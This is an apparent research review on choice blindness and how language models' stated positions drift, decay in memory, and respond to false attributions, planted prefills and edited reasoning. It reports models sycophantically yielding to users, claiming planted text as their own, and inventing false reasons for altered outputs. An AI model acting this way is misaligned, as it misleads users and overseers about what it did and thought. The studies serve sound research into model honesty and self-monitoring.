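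In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) gave participants an even easier way to object. Participants chose between faces on a computer and explained each choice by clicking a button, with options including "eyes", "mouth" and "I chose the other card". The 77 students in the first experiment still reported only about one swap in five. Marchant and colleagues add that earlier studies had repeatedly failed to link choice blindness to how compliant people are or how much they want to make a good impression.

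Their own results show that the social setting does matter. Partway through the first experiment, a fake Windows error appeared, and an actor playing a researcher came to fix it. He acted confident with some students and admitted to others that he didn't really know what he was doing. At the next swap, 44% of students who had met the incompetent researcher reported it, compared with 11% who had met the competent one and 13% of a group that saw no error. By the last swap, the differences were no longer significant. The pattern was similar when 41 students in the waiting room heard gossip about the laboratory, and when 442 people read a welcome message online, though the online effect was small.

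Marchant and colleagues suggest that a swap produces a faint sense of error, which people report only if it passes a threshold. Someone who trusts the experimenter needs a stronger sense of error before blaming the experiment rather than themselves. In two of the three experiments, people who expected incompetence also reported slightly more swaps that had never happened, which is consistent with a lower threshold. Even people with good reason to suspect a mistake left more than half of the swaps unreported.

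Weak preferences may explain some of the missed swaps, but not all of them. People notice more often when they are confident or have strong opinions. In the second of Strandberg and colleagues' experiments, people's average confidence was 77 out of 100 for the answers they later corrected and 58 for those they let through. But in the moral survey, people missed 31% of the reversals even when they had chosen one end of the scale, so that a 1 had in effect become a 9. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* found that making the choice more personally relevant didn't help younger people notice. People may also miss swaps when judging is the task itself. In *Aligning to Illusions*, human annotators comparing AI-written texts failed to notice 91% of the swaps.

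The most serious challenge comes from *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025). In its first experiment, 41 people used a computer to choose one colour photograph from each of a series of pairs. Eight times, the computer then showed them the wrong picture as their choice, and they looked at it for five seconds before explaining why they had chosen it. They remarked on 56% of the swaps. After the researchers revealed the manipulation, participants picked out 84% of the swapped pairs from a sheet and wrongly picked only about 3% of the others.

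When the researchers asked, before the reveal, whether anything about the experiment had been special, 30 of the 41 people mentioned the changed pictures. Ten people had reported no swaps during the task, but nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Eight of the ten also said they had given reasons for pictures they hadn't chosen. If they knew this at the time, they were playing along, and their invented reasons were not confabulations.

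The researchers also measured participants' pupils, which widen when people are surprised. The pupils widened more for swapped pictures than for ordinary ones, even when participants did not report the swap.

This is good evidence that people can often notice a swap without reporting it, but the 84% may exaggerate how often. The sheet showed both pictures in each pair, so a person who remembered explaining one but much preferred the other could have inferred a swap. The task also gave people more chances to become suspicious. Half of the choices they had to explain were false, and they reported swaps more often as the task went on. Only 10 of the 41 participants reported the first swap at the time, although 31 identified it later. In the 2005 experiment, which had three swaps, people given a similar chance to pick out the false photographs still found few.

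Wider pupils don't establish that someone was aware of the swap either. In the Argentine experiment, people who left a false answer uncorrected rated their confidence in it at 74 out of 100 on average, compared with 80 for similar unaltered answers. Rieznik and colleagues call this "unconscious detection", but it could equally be a mild doubt that people didn't think was worth acting on.

An objection doesn't prove that someone remembers accurately, either. In *The right face at the wrong place* (2024), Vogel, Hall and colleagues found that people confidently rejected a face they had wanted when they reached it through the wrong hand movement. The participants seem to have judged their choice partly by how their hand had moved.

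Some participants in the political experiments may also have noticed that an answer was false without saying so. Their attitudes could have shifted anyway, as happened with Bem and McConnell's essay writers, who knew they were arguing for the other side. Strandberg and colleagues believe that their participants took the false answers for their own, and they cite earlier work in which swaps distorted people's memories of simpler choices. But they did not ask anyone to recall their original political ratings. Their experiments therefore show that a false record can change a person's attitude, but not that the person has to believe the record.

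## How models' positions shift in use and what record remains

A language model can misremember a position only if that position has changed. Several experiments since 2025 show that positions change in ordinary use, without further training or tampering with the transcript. The text the model has afterwards is often a poor record of its original position.

### Debate, persuasion and reading

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, measured positions before and after four kinds of task. Their design has three steps:

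1. The researchers ask a model a question with nothing else in its context.
2. The model carries out a task, which fills its context with text.
3. The researchers ask the same question again, with that text in the context.

In two of the tasks, one model tried to change the position of another from a different developer. The two models either debated a question from opposite sides, or one spent ten rounds trying to persuade the other with a single technique, such as giving facts or appealing to empathy. The researchers used 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that raised safety concerns, and picked cases on which the models initially disagreed. One dilemma was whether a city should let street artists use loudspeakers and projectors without the right permits.

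The other two tasks involved no deliberate persuasion. A model read up to 80,000 words of political or historical writing, or researched the same subject on the web. It answered 51 questions on issues such as gun control and abortion before and after each task.

Geng and colleagues measured models' stated beliefs by having them choose between two opposing statements. They measured behaviour by having the models describe what they would do in a situation or act through simulated tools, and another model judged which side each action supported. These actions are sometimes weak evidence of an opinion. In one scenario, the model ran a border checkpoint, and turning away a traveller without documents counted as support for stricter immigration controls, though the model might only have been following the rules.

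The table gives the percentage of cases in which the position changed, with stated belief first and behaviour second.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion with facts | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
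| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |

GPT-5 changed its stated belief in more than half the debates. When it rated its agreement from 0 to 100 instead, its rating moved an average of 29.2 points toward the other side. Stated beliefs mostly changed in the early rounds of persuasion, while behaviour kept changing as the conversation went on. So a model's stated belief can differ from its behaviour partway through a conversation, and the correct answer to "what did you think at the start?" may depend on which of the two is meant.

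Some of these changes are probably noise. The main results include no control in which the researchers asked a model the same question twice. For a rough idea of how much models vary, *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* reran 148 conversations with identical settings, and the final verdict matched in 79.1% of them. Whole conversations vary more than single answers, but a change of 5 or 10% after web research still may not mean much. The effect of reading is harder to dismiss as noise, because stated beliefs consistently moved toward the politics of the text.

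Geng and colleagues also looked for the passages that caused the shifts. On a smaller set of ten questions, 90% of Grok 4's stated beliefs shifted after it read conservative texts, and the figure was still 90% when the researchers blanked out the 200 sentences most closely related to each question. For progressive texts and for DeepSeek V3.1, the results went up and down without a clear pattern. The shift therefore doesn't seem to depend on a particular argument that the model could later identify. According to Ross, people look for a reason to think they have changed, and assume they haven't if they find none. A model that reasoned the same way after reading a long book would probably conclude that it had always held its current view.

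The experiment provides A0 and A1 but not R, because no prompt asks the model to recall its first answer. The model might also have little evidence of that answer, since the context for the second measurement, as Geng and colleagues define it, contains the text from the task but not the first answer. After a debate, the model could reread its own opening arguments and infer which side it had been on, but not whether it had answered 65 or 85. After reading a book, it could consult nothing of its own except a summary of the book.

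### Shifts that start from neutrality

When models changed their verdict in *Measuring Opinion Bias*, they usually went from being neutral or refusing to answer to taking a side, rather than from one opinion to another. In the study, a model played the user and discussed 38 topics in Brazilian Portuguese with 13 assistants, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Another model classified the assistants' replies as agreeing with a claim, disagreeing, staying neutral or refusing to engage. The assistants kept the same verdict through all five turns in only 31.5% of conversations. In 49.1% of the conversations classified turn by turn, the assistant started out neutral or refused, and ended up taking a side. These made up nearly three-quarters of the conversations in which the verdict changed.

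An accurate recollection in these cases would be "I didn't take a side at first". A model that instead reports having always agreed has misremembered, but a measure of recall bias may not capture the error. A researcher can score a neutral answer as 50 on a 100-point scale, but a refusal has no position on that scale.

The user's behavior also affects what the transcript preserves. When the simulated user had a view and asked for the assistant's opinion, the share of replies that matched the user's side rose from 22% in the first turn to 71% in the fifth. When the user argued without asking for an opinion, the share rose from 41% to 78%. In many of these arguments, the assistant had already conceded in its first reply, so the start of the transcript would not show what it would have said to a neutral user.

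The researchers also tested whether a user could change a position that the assistant already held. They took 200 cases in which an assistant had picked a side while talking to a neutral user, and then had a simulated user argue the opposite. The assistant ended up on the user's side in 71.0% of cases when Claude Opus 4.6 played the user, and in 59.3% when the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did. Three of the assistants (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking) gave way in only 6 to 27% of cases.

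These shifts are large, but they are differences between two separate conversations. The assistant took its original side with the neutral user and may never have stated it to the user who argued. If the second user asked what the assistant had first thought, that conversation might contain no earlier answer for it to recall. A recall test needs the model to state its first position somewhere that the later question can refer to.

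### Newer models

The few results on newer models are mixed. *To Manipulate or Not* reports 480 debates of 20 rounds each on whether human activity is the main cause of climate change, using GPT-6 Luna and the older Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. In each debate, only one of the two models had an assigned stance. Both rated their positions throughout, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (natural causes) to 6 (human causes).

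In debates about the cause of climate change with no assigned stance, GPT-6 Luna started at an average of 5.91 and shifted by only −0.11 points against another copy of itself and +0.03 against Gemini. Gemini started at 4.72 and shifted by −0.93 against Luna and −0.63 against another copy of itself. The result is encouraging for Luna, the newer model, but Luna started almost at the top of the scale, and the question was one of scientific fact. Luna might be much less steady on a moral question with no settled answer.

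Luna's ratings did drift when the researchers told it which stance to argue. Averaged over all the assigned stances, they moved toward human causation by 1.23 points against another Luna and 1.16 against Gemini. In effect, Luna moved from the assigned stance back toward the view it held without one. A later question about its original position is therefore ambiguous, because it could refer to the stance Luna was told to argue or the view it would have given unprompted.

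The design also shows how software can give a model its current position without its earlier one. On each turn, the model without an assigned stance received a written statement of its current opinion before responding to its opponent.

A model's final position in a debate may also be a poor clue to its first. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. When copies of the same model debated, their replies settled into a pattern characteristic of that model, even when neither copy had a side to argue. When different models debated, some pulled their partners toward their own habits. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a strong pull, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. Ko and Geiping mostly compared numerical representations of the text, which reflect style as well as opinion, so applying their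 results to models' positions assumes that opinions settle in the same way.

### The essay experiment

A model's own writing can also shift its position. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) adapted the kind of essay task that Bem and McConnell gave to people. They asked GPT-4o to write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, then examined its attitude toward him. In two preregistered studies, its attitude moved in the direction of the essay. The effect was much larger when the prompt offered an apparent choice of which essay to write.

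The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the work in May 2025. The effect of choice attracted particular attention because it resembles a pattern in people. People who choose to write an essay tend to change their attitudes more than people who are ordered to write one, because they can't attribute what they wrote to orders.

Critics objected to the psychological language. In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins and colleagues argued that seemingly irrelevant features of a prompt can change a model's responses in extreme and unintuitive ways, and that this doesn't require anything like a self. They called the results "context window effects". In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues answered that they had never taken the results as a sign of sentience and offered new data against the critics' evidence.

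Writing an essay doesn't change a model's weights, so in one sense the context has to explain the whole shift. If the researchers had deleted the essay and the instructions and asked about Putin again, GPT-4o would have been in the same state as before it wrote anything. The patients with amnesia, by contrast, kept their changed preferences after forgetting the choice that changed them. How the model uses the text is still disputed.

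The simplest possibility is that favourable text makes further favourable text more likely. This would produce a shift whether or not the model had a choice, but it would produce a larger shift with a choice only if GPT-4o also wrote more forceful essays in that condition.

The model might also treat the transcript as evidence about the assistant whose next line it is producing. An assistant that chose to praise Putin probably thinks better of him than one that did so on request. According to Bem's self-perception theory, people draw this kind of inference about themselves, and an outsider reading the transcript could draw it too. This inference would explain the effect of choice without assuming that the model feels discomfort at being inconsistent. A researcher could test this by showing the same transcript to a different model and asking it to guess GPT-4o's attitude. If the guesses also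 depended on whether GPT-4o had a choice, reading the transcript would be enough to produce the effect.

The same inference could distort recall. Suppose a model rates Putin unfavourably, writes the favourable essay and then loses the record of the rating. The essay is now the best evidence in the model's context of what it thinks, and perhaps of what it has always thought. The essay experiment showed that the later attitude shifts, but it did not show that the model would misreport the earlier one.

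### What changes inside the model

So far, the evidence for drift comes from models' statements and actions. Researchers have also looked for changes in the internal activity that produces the answers.

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* used Gemma 3 27B, a model from Google whose weights anyone can download. The researchers gave it yes-or-no questions with true and false answers, and trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to distinguish the true answers from the false ones. They then put a long conversation in the model's context and applied the classifier again.

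In one conversation, the assistant started by describing the spiritual power of chakras and ended by calling itself a god. Afterwards, the classifier's scores for questions about chakras had reversed, so that false answers scored as true. The model's accuracy on these questions fell from 77.8% to 0%, while its accuracy on basic science fell only from 99% to 95%.

This conversation was a script from another source, which the researchers replayed as though Gemma had written it. When they had Gemma hold its own similar conversation about consciousness, the result was much the same. A science fiction story that the user had openly requested had far less effect. This fits the researchers' explanation that the model is playing a role. Smaller versions of Gemma changed less, and the smallest one tested changed very little.

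A model that is answering in character may stay in character when asked about its past. For example, if the model that declared itself a god were asked what it believed before the conversation turned to chakras, it could easily say that it had always known it was a god.

The researchers note that asking a question may alter the representation, because it can change the role the model is playing. Martorell and Bianchi found this kind of disturbance when they asked models about their moods. They also compared how self-ratings and internal states drift over time, using 100 ten-turn conversations with each model. After every reply, they asked the model to rate how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was from 0 to 9, then removed the question and answer so they wouldn't affect the rest of the conversation. They also tracked each state with a *probe*, a direction in the model's internal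 activity that separates, for example, happy from sad responses.

Between the first and last turns, the average ratings of happiness, interest and focus rose, while the probe scores for the same states fell by 0.33 to 0.63 standard deviations. Both measures rose for impulsivity, the fourth state.

The probes could be wrong, since they may pick up the tone of the text rather than a state behind it. But they passed some checks. When Martorell and Bianchi shifted a model's internal activity along a probe's direction, another model identified the intended mood in the response with a median accuracy of 82%. The shift also usually changed the model's self-rating in the expected direction, so the ratings depend on these internal states to some extent. However, a model's rating of itself also rose and fell with its rating of the user, almost as closely as with its rating of "the assistant" in the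 third person, so part of what it reports may be the general mood of the conversation.

No one has run the same comparison for moral or political positions. If these positions behave like moods, a model could recall its first rating correctly and still give a misleading account of how its position had changed.

### How the record decays

In most of these experiments, the whole conversation fits in the model's context. But agents, which are models that carry out long tasks using tools, can produce far more text than the context can hold. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews how memory systems handle the excess. The paper is conceptual, not experimental, but it helps show where an old opinion could be lost.

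Besides cutting off the oldest text, some systems discard whatever the agent hasn't used recently. In one scheme that Lam and colleagues describe, each stored item has a weight

w = exp(−(t / η)^κ)

where t is the time since the agent last retrieved the item, η sets how quickly the weight falls, and κ sets the shape of the decline. If η is 20 turns and κ is 1, an item that the agent hasn't needed for 40 turns has a weight of e⁻², or about 0.14. The system archives or deletes items once their weight falls below a threshold. An opinion that the model gave once and nobody mentioned again would be an early casualty.

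Summaries are riskier than deletion because they look like a record, whereas deletion leaves a gap that the model could report. An agent may replace a detailed episode with a short synopsis and later condense that synopsis. Each version becomes the source for the next, so errors build up. Lam and colleagues call this process *semantic drift*.

Many agents also edit their own notes by adding items, deleting them, or overwriting old values with new ones. Overwriting makes sense for a user's address, where only the latest value matters, but it erases the history of an opinion. Suppose an agent notes that it rated a claim at 70, then changes the note to 40 after an argument. If it later reads out 40 when asked for its original rating, its recall bias is 1, but the error is in the record, as with a faulty summary.

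In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) measured how poorly a model's written argument can preserve the stance it was assigned. They gave a model a claim and one of five stances, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", and had it write a short argument from that stance. In a fresh call, the same model then read the argument without seeing the original instruction and identified the stance. They did this 100 times for each stance on each of 112 debate topics.

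Their main measure, the *stance preservation rate*, is the average chance that the second call recovers the stance given to the first:

SPR = (T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + T₄ + T₅) / 5

where each T is the recovery rate for one of the five stances. A perfect pipeline would score 1, and random guessing would score 0.2. None of the nine models scored above 0.7 with the standard prompts. The recovery rates for three of them were:

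| Original stance | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4.1 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 99.6% | 96.2% | 85.7% |
| Agree | 14.7% | 59.9% | 67.4% |
| Neutral | 70.3% | 80.0% | 67.5% |
| Disagree | 13.6% | 16.8% | 64.2% |
| Disagree strongly | 98.2% | 90.3% | 51.5% |
| Average (SPR) | 59.3% | 68.6% | 67.3% |

GPT-5.4 preserved strong views almost perfectly but mild ones hardly at all, mainly because it turned mild views into strong ones. Its score rose to 0.775 when the researchers had it check its work and gave it more room to reason, but strengthening mild views was still the most common error.

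Writing an argument differs from writing a memory note, because a model arguing for a mild view may make it sound strong, whereas a summary of a conversation isn't meant to persuade anyone. Liu and colleagues do cite earlier research on cases closer to memory notes, which found that automatic news summaries often changed an article's political stance, and that when models rewrote a message repeatedly, the changes accumulated in particular directions.

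An error of this sort can look like several different failures of recall. Suppose a model rates a claim at 70 and saves its view only as prose. If it later reads that prose as strong agreement, it might report having started at 90. If its current position is 40, its recall bias is (70 − 90) / (70 − 40) = −0.67, so it seems to exaggerate how far it has moved. If its current position is 90, the bias is (70 − 90) / (70 − 90) = 1, so it seems to have forgotten that it moved at all. The same faulty note causes both results, but a researcher who saw only the three numbers could not identify it as the cause. Saving the number 70 alongside the prose would avoid the problem, because the model would no longer have to infer its earlier rating from the prose.

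## What models do when told they chose something else

A user can misdescribe a model's choice even when the model's record of it is intact. Suppose a model picks answer B and the user thanks it for picking A. The model can reread its reply and object, or go along with the user and explain why A is better. It is in roughly the same position as the people who had to explain why they chose a photograph they had rejected.

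### The same trick with people and models

*Aligning to Illusions* describes a choice blindness experiment on people and a related one on models. Both used pairs of AI-written answers from a dataset for *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people pick the better of two answers and training then makes a model more likely to give the kind they prefer.

In the human experiment, 50 online workers each compared 20 pairs of answers. After half of the choices, they saw one answer by itself and were asked why they had chosen it. Four times per person, the answer shown was the one they had rejected, labeled "You selected this response as the better one." Workers objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 never objected.

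But when language models sorted their written reasons by which answer the reasons fitted, only 42 sets (21%) fitted the substituted one. For example, one person had chosen an explanation that linked Lucifer's name "morning star" to Venus, but then praised a substituted answer that described Lucifer as a planet, calling it "specific and accurate". Another 69 sets of reasons (34.5%) fitted the answer the person had really chosen, and 71 were too vague to fit either. The paper treats the 69 as a sign of implicit memory, but some of these people may have written their reasons without reading the new page closely.

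The model experiment covered fifteen models from eight companies, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1. The models compared 200 pairs of answers, picked one from each pair and explained why, and this reply stayed in their context. The experimenter then sent one of three follow-ups. For a model that had chosen B, they were:

- **False attribution:** a calm statement that the model had preferred A, with a request to say what made A stronger.
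- **Pressure:** a correct statement that it had preferred B, followed by the opinion that A was much better and that the model should reconsider.
- **Control:** a correct statement that it had preferred B, in the same words as the false one.

Nine models accepted the false attribution in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%. Under pressure, the median acceptance rate was 91.4%. (This median covers thirteen models, because a coding error had mixed a false attribution into the pressure condition for the other two.)

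A model that gave in to pressure had changed its answer, but it hadn't necessarily misremembered anything, since the user had just correctly told it what it chose. Pressure pushes the model to change its current position, A1, while a false attribution gives it a wrong recalled position, R, which it can accept or correct.

The models could reread both answers and their own reasons, whereas the human participants saw only the wrong answer. People would probably have caught far more swaps with their own written choice in front of them, so the low rates for false attribution don't mean that models monitor themselves better than people do.

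When a model accepted a false attribution, its answer could look a lot like human choice blindness. DeepSeek-V3 corrected 99 of 100 false attributions in a pilot, but the paper describes a case in which it accepted one. The model had picked response B, saying that B at least tried to move the discussion toward a solution, and had called response A unhelpful, repetitive and vague. When the experimenter told it that it had preferred A and asked why, DeepSeek-V3 answered "Choice: A", praised A for directly addressing the user's request for specific information, and criticised B for introducing a confusing tangent.

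The model originally chose B, so these new reasons can't explain that choice. But the follow-up question prompted it to argue for A, and in the quoted reply it makes a new choice without mentioning the old one. It may have treated the question as a request to defend A or to judge the pair again, rather than as a claim about the past.

### Checking the transcript

The paper argues that models that object to a false attribution are matching text rather than monitoring themselves. Its main evidence comes from a further condition in which the model's first reply gave only the chosen letter, without reasons. There, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance of false attributions rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. The abstract presents this rise as the general result, but only four of the fifteen models showed a significant increase. Acceptance fell in one model, and six rejected nearly all false attributions whether or not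 their first reply included reasons.

"Text matching" is probably a fair description of what the models do, but it is a weak criticism, because rereading a transcript is the most reliable way to find out what one said. Rereading is retrieval, not memory of a stance, since a different model that had never seen the two answers before could read the same transcript and correct the user just as well.

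When DeepSeek-R1 had answered with only a letter, it went along with the user's false claim about that answer roughly half the time. The letter was still in the context, so this doesn't show a loss of memory. Perhaps a single letter does little to counter a user's confident statement, while a paragraph in favour of B makes it harder for the model to switch to defending A.

An experimenter would also have to delete the letter to test whether a model retains anything beyond the text. Even then, a correct objection would be hard to interpret, because the model could compare the two answers again, find that it prefers B, and infer that it had chosen B before.

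Like people, models were also more likely to accept a false attribution when their first preference was weak. However, the study counted a preference as weak if it disagreed with the human annotators' choice, which measures how unusual the preference was rather than how strong it was.

### The pull of a visible answer

Seeing an earlier answer lets a model check what it said, but it also makes the model more likely to repeat it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, the researchers measured this pull by asking models which of two latitudes belonged to a city. They calculated the model's confidence from its internal scores for the two options, not from anything it wrote:

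confidence in option i = exp(xᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ / τ)

where xᵢ is the score for option i, and τ is a constant that the researchers set so that confidence would match accuracy. For Gemma 3 12B, the main model in the study, τ was 3.3. If option a scores 3.3 higher than option b, the model's confidence in a is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73.

Reading these scores adds nothing to the text, so the researchers could learn how confident the model was at first without giving it a record of that confidence. This is impossible with people, because asking them how sure they are gives them something to remember.

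The model then answered the question again. The second prompt either displayed its first answer or put "xx" in its place, and some prompts added made-up advice attributed to another model. Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see the first one and 32.5% when it couldn't. When the advice contradicted its first answer, the rates were 39.2% and 85.0%. With a visible answer and no advice, it never changed its answer. Overall, seeing the answer raised Gemma's confidence in it by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the answer contained no new information about the city.

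In another experiment, Gemma had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the planted wrong answer 74.5% of the time but its own correct answer only 8.8% of the time, so it wasn't simply copying the earlier answer.

The pull almost disappeared when the researchers presented the visible answer as a different model's. They attribute the pull to a drive for self-consistency. A more modest explanation is that speakers in a conversation usually stand by what they have just said, and the model continues that pattern. Under either explanation, the effect depends on whose answer it appears to be, which an experimenter can change with a few words.

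A model's stated certainty may not show whether its account is accurate. Kumaran (2026) found in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that a model's stated confidence reflects how ready it is to commit to an answer, while its underlying probabilities follow the evidence and the answer's correctness. If the same is true of recollections, a model that says it is certain it chose A may only be ready to defend A.

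A choice can also distort what a model remembers about the options. Zhuang, Cao and colleagues, in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, adapted a test of *choice-supportive bias*, people's tendency to remember the options they chose as better than they were. Seventeen models chose one option from each of five pairs. Each option had ten features, some good (such as very comfortable seats) and some bad (such as an unidentified rattle). The models then had to say which option each feature belonged to, with some new features mixed in.

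Most models tended to attribute good features to the option they had chosen, even though all the information was still in the context. The bias was generally smaller in larger models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant bias. The GPT models also tended to attribute *bad* features to the chosen option, so their errors didn't always favor it. The experiment tested recall of facts about the options, not of the models' own positions, but it shows that models can misreport information they still have access to.

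### Planting a false answer

In the false attribution experiment, the user's claim contradicted the transcript. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) falsified the transcript itself, which is closer to handing someone a photograph they didn't choose.

The researchers started with 1,527 trivial questions, such as whether tea is better than coffee. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way across seven wordings, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5. They then inserted a reply in which the model appeared to have chosen the other option, and had the user ask for one final answer. Afterwards, they asked the model whether someone had inserted any of its earlier text.

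Claude Opus 4.5 recognised only about 9% of the planted replies, although it never flagged its own text as planted. Its final answer differed from the planted one in about a third of cases, usually without the model recognising that the reply was false. In the other two-thirds, it kept the planted preference, which contradicted its answers to all seven earlier wordings.

A false record of a model's earlier position changed its current one, as in the experiments on people's political attitudes. In about 91% of cases, Claude Opus 4.5 also said that all of its earlier text was its own, even though it had not written the planted reply.

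That statement about its past was false but not unreasonable, because a model has nearly always written the text that appears in its replies, and the researchers required an immediate answer with no reasoning. The questions were also deliberately trivial. A model might be less likely to stick with a planted answer to a moral question if that meant defending something it usually rejects.

Different cues affected whether models recognised a planted reply and whether they abandoned it. Rewriting the planted text in another model's style made the Claude models much more likely to recognise it, but had little effect on whether they abandoned it. Whether a model returned to its original answer depended much more on whether the planted text contradicted its usual preference. A model that goes back to coffee after a planted reply in favour of tea may therefore have reached the same preference again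 without remembering its earlier choice.

Four of the eight models in the study hardly ever recognised planted text. Claude Opus 4.5 did better with other kinds of tampering. It recognised about 35% of cases in which the researchers planted reasoning against its preference, and 95% with the most helpful prompting they tried. However, the researchers couldn't insert text into its hidden reasoning, so they put the planted reasoning in its visible reply.

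### Edited reasoning

Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, tested four open models (GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B) on their own reasoning about difficult questions, mostly in mathematics and science. The researchers altered half of the reasoning texts and asked the models whether each one had been changed, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

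When warned about possible edits, the models were usually only slightly better than chance at detecting them, and often not significantly better. This was true even when the researchers had deleted the second half of the reasoning or replaced all of it with another model's. Without a warning, the models did no better than chance.

In another test, the researchers edited a single step, told the models what kind of edit it was, and asked them to find it. On one set of questions, the models found an irrelevant inserted step 42.5% to 89.5% of the time, but a deleted or reworded step only a few percent of the time.

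Napa and colleagues also had the models look for edits in other models' reasoning, and the models did about as well as with their own. The little skill they had was therefore probably a general ability to spot odd reasoning, not special knowledge of themselves.

Proprietary models might do better, but their developers don't let outsiders edit their reasoning, so Napa and colleagues couldn't test them.

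### "I was trying to be playful"

In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) altered models' answers as the models wrote them. Nineteen open models, with roughly 2 to 72 billion parameters, answered 100 simple factual questions. Whenever a model wrote "the", software replaced it with an unrelated word, such as "scarf", and the model had to continue from the altered text. Cetoli used 100 such words, plus the phrase "Mandela effect" (a false memory that many people share), for a total of 10,100 trials per model.

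A jury of three language models then judged the replies. Depending on the model tested, 62% to 97% of replies became incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the odd word, and 1% to 46% included a remark that a word was out of place. The jury found a statement that a word had been replaced in fewer than 0.1% of all replies.

Even that figure may be too high. In one reply with that label, Qwen2.5-72B listed the days of the week starting with "Hammock, Monday, Tuesday" and then advised replacing "hammock" with "Sunday". This corrects the list but doesn't show that the model detected any interference with its answer.

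Models that did comment on the odd word usually offered an innocent explanation. Gemma 3 27B said it had been trying to be playful. Qwen2.5-14B attributed the word to a typo in the user's question. On another trial, Qwen2.5-72B apologised for writing "Rowboat" and said it had meant to write "That's all!" It had actually written "the" at that point, so both the mistake and the intention it described were false. These are unusually clear cases of false retrospective reports because Cetoli knew exactly what the model had written before the software changed it.

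The benchmark also measured *surprisal*, which is higher when a model considers the next word less likely:

surprisal = −ln p(next word | text so far)

Average surprisal rose in all nineteen models after the substitutions. Cetoli interprets this as a sign that the models register the swap internally, even when they don't mention it. But an odd word makes the text after it harder to predict whether or not the model wrote that word, so the rise doesn't show that the models recognised the word as not their own.

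The experiment has other limits. The models were fairly small, several ran in compressed form, and the default settings may have left some models' reasoning modes off. The manipulation was also strange, because the software kept replacing "the" while models tried to describe the problem. This helps explain why Qwen2.5-32B wrote that "Lantern is replaced with lantern". A typo is also a sensible guess when a stray word appears, since typos are far more common than secret interference. The benchmark is therefore better evidence that these models invent explanations than that they can't recognise a false position.

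### Failing to notice, deferring and inventing reasons

A model that accepts a false account of its choice may have missed the error, or it may have detected it and deferred to the user. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested how much deference depends on the form of the conversation. They had eight models answer multiple-choice questions and collected opposing answers from other models. They then showed each model an opposing answer, either as a user's follow-up or side by side with its original answer, and asked it to pick one.

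The models chose the opposing answer more often when it came from a user, even when the argument was identical. They also gave in more readily to casual remarks with little justification than to more formal criticism.

Some of the acceptances in *Aligning to Illusions* may therefore have been deference, even though the false attribution was stated calmly. A researcher could test this by showing the model the same transcript in a fresh conversation, as an exchange between two other parties, and asking which answer the assistant chose. If the model answers B there but accepts the user's claim that it chose A, it can identify the original choice from the transcript and has deferred to the user.

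Whether a model notices a problem also depends on its task. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, models could identify most unhelpful thoughts when asked to look for them, but tended to continue from the same thoughts when they appeared in their own reasoning. So a model that continues from a false reply without objecting might still have recognised the problem if asked to review the reply.

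Models also give slanted reasons for choices they really made. In a second test by Zhuang and colleagues, models chose between two candidates and then interpreted neutral facts about each. All nineteen models put a negative slant on the facts about the candidate they had rejected, while most described the facts about their chosen candidate neutrally or favourably. A fluent argument for an option is therefore weak evidence that a model believes it chose that option.

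These failures don't always occur together. When Qwen2.5-72B apologised for "Rowboat", it invented an explanation even though it had noticed the odd word and the user hadn't suggested any explanation. A model that switches to A under pressure may be deferring while still remembering that it chose B. DeepSeek-V3's praise of response A could have come from any of these failures, because the experimenter told the model what it had preferred instead of asking.

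## Whether a model can reach its earlier state

When someone asks a model an open question about its past, such as "What number did you give at the start?", the model could answer from the transcript, from internal results it computed while reading and writing the transcript, or by guessing. Researchers have begun to separate these possibilities by altering a model's internal activity and checking whether its reports about the past change. In several experiments, they found that a model used a trace of its earlier activity, though none of the experiments involved an opinion that had drifted. Some questions about the past, however, have no true answer.

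### Choices that were never made

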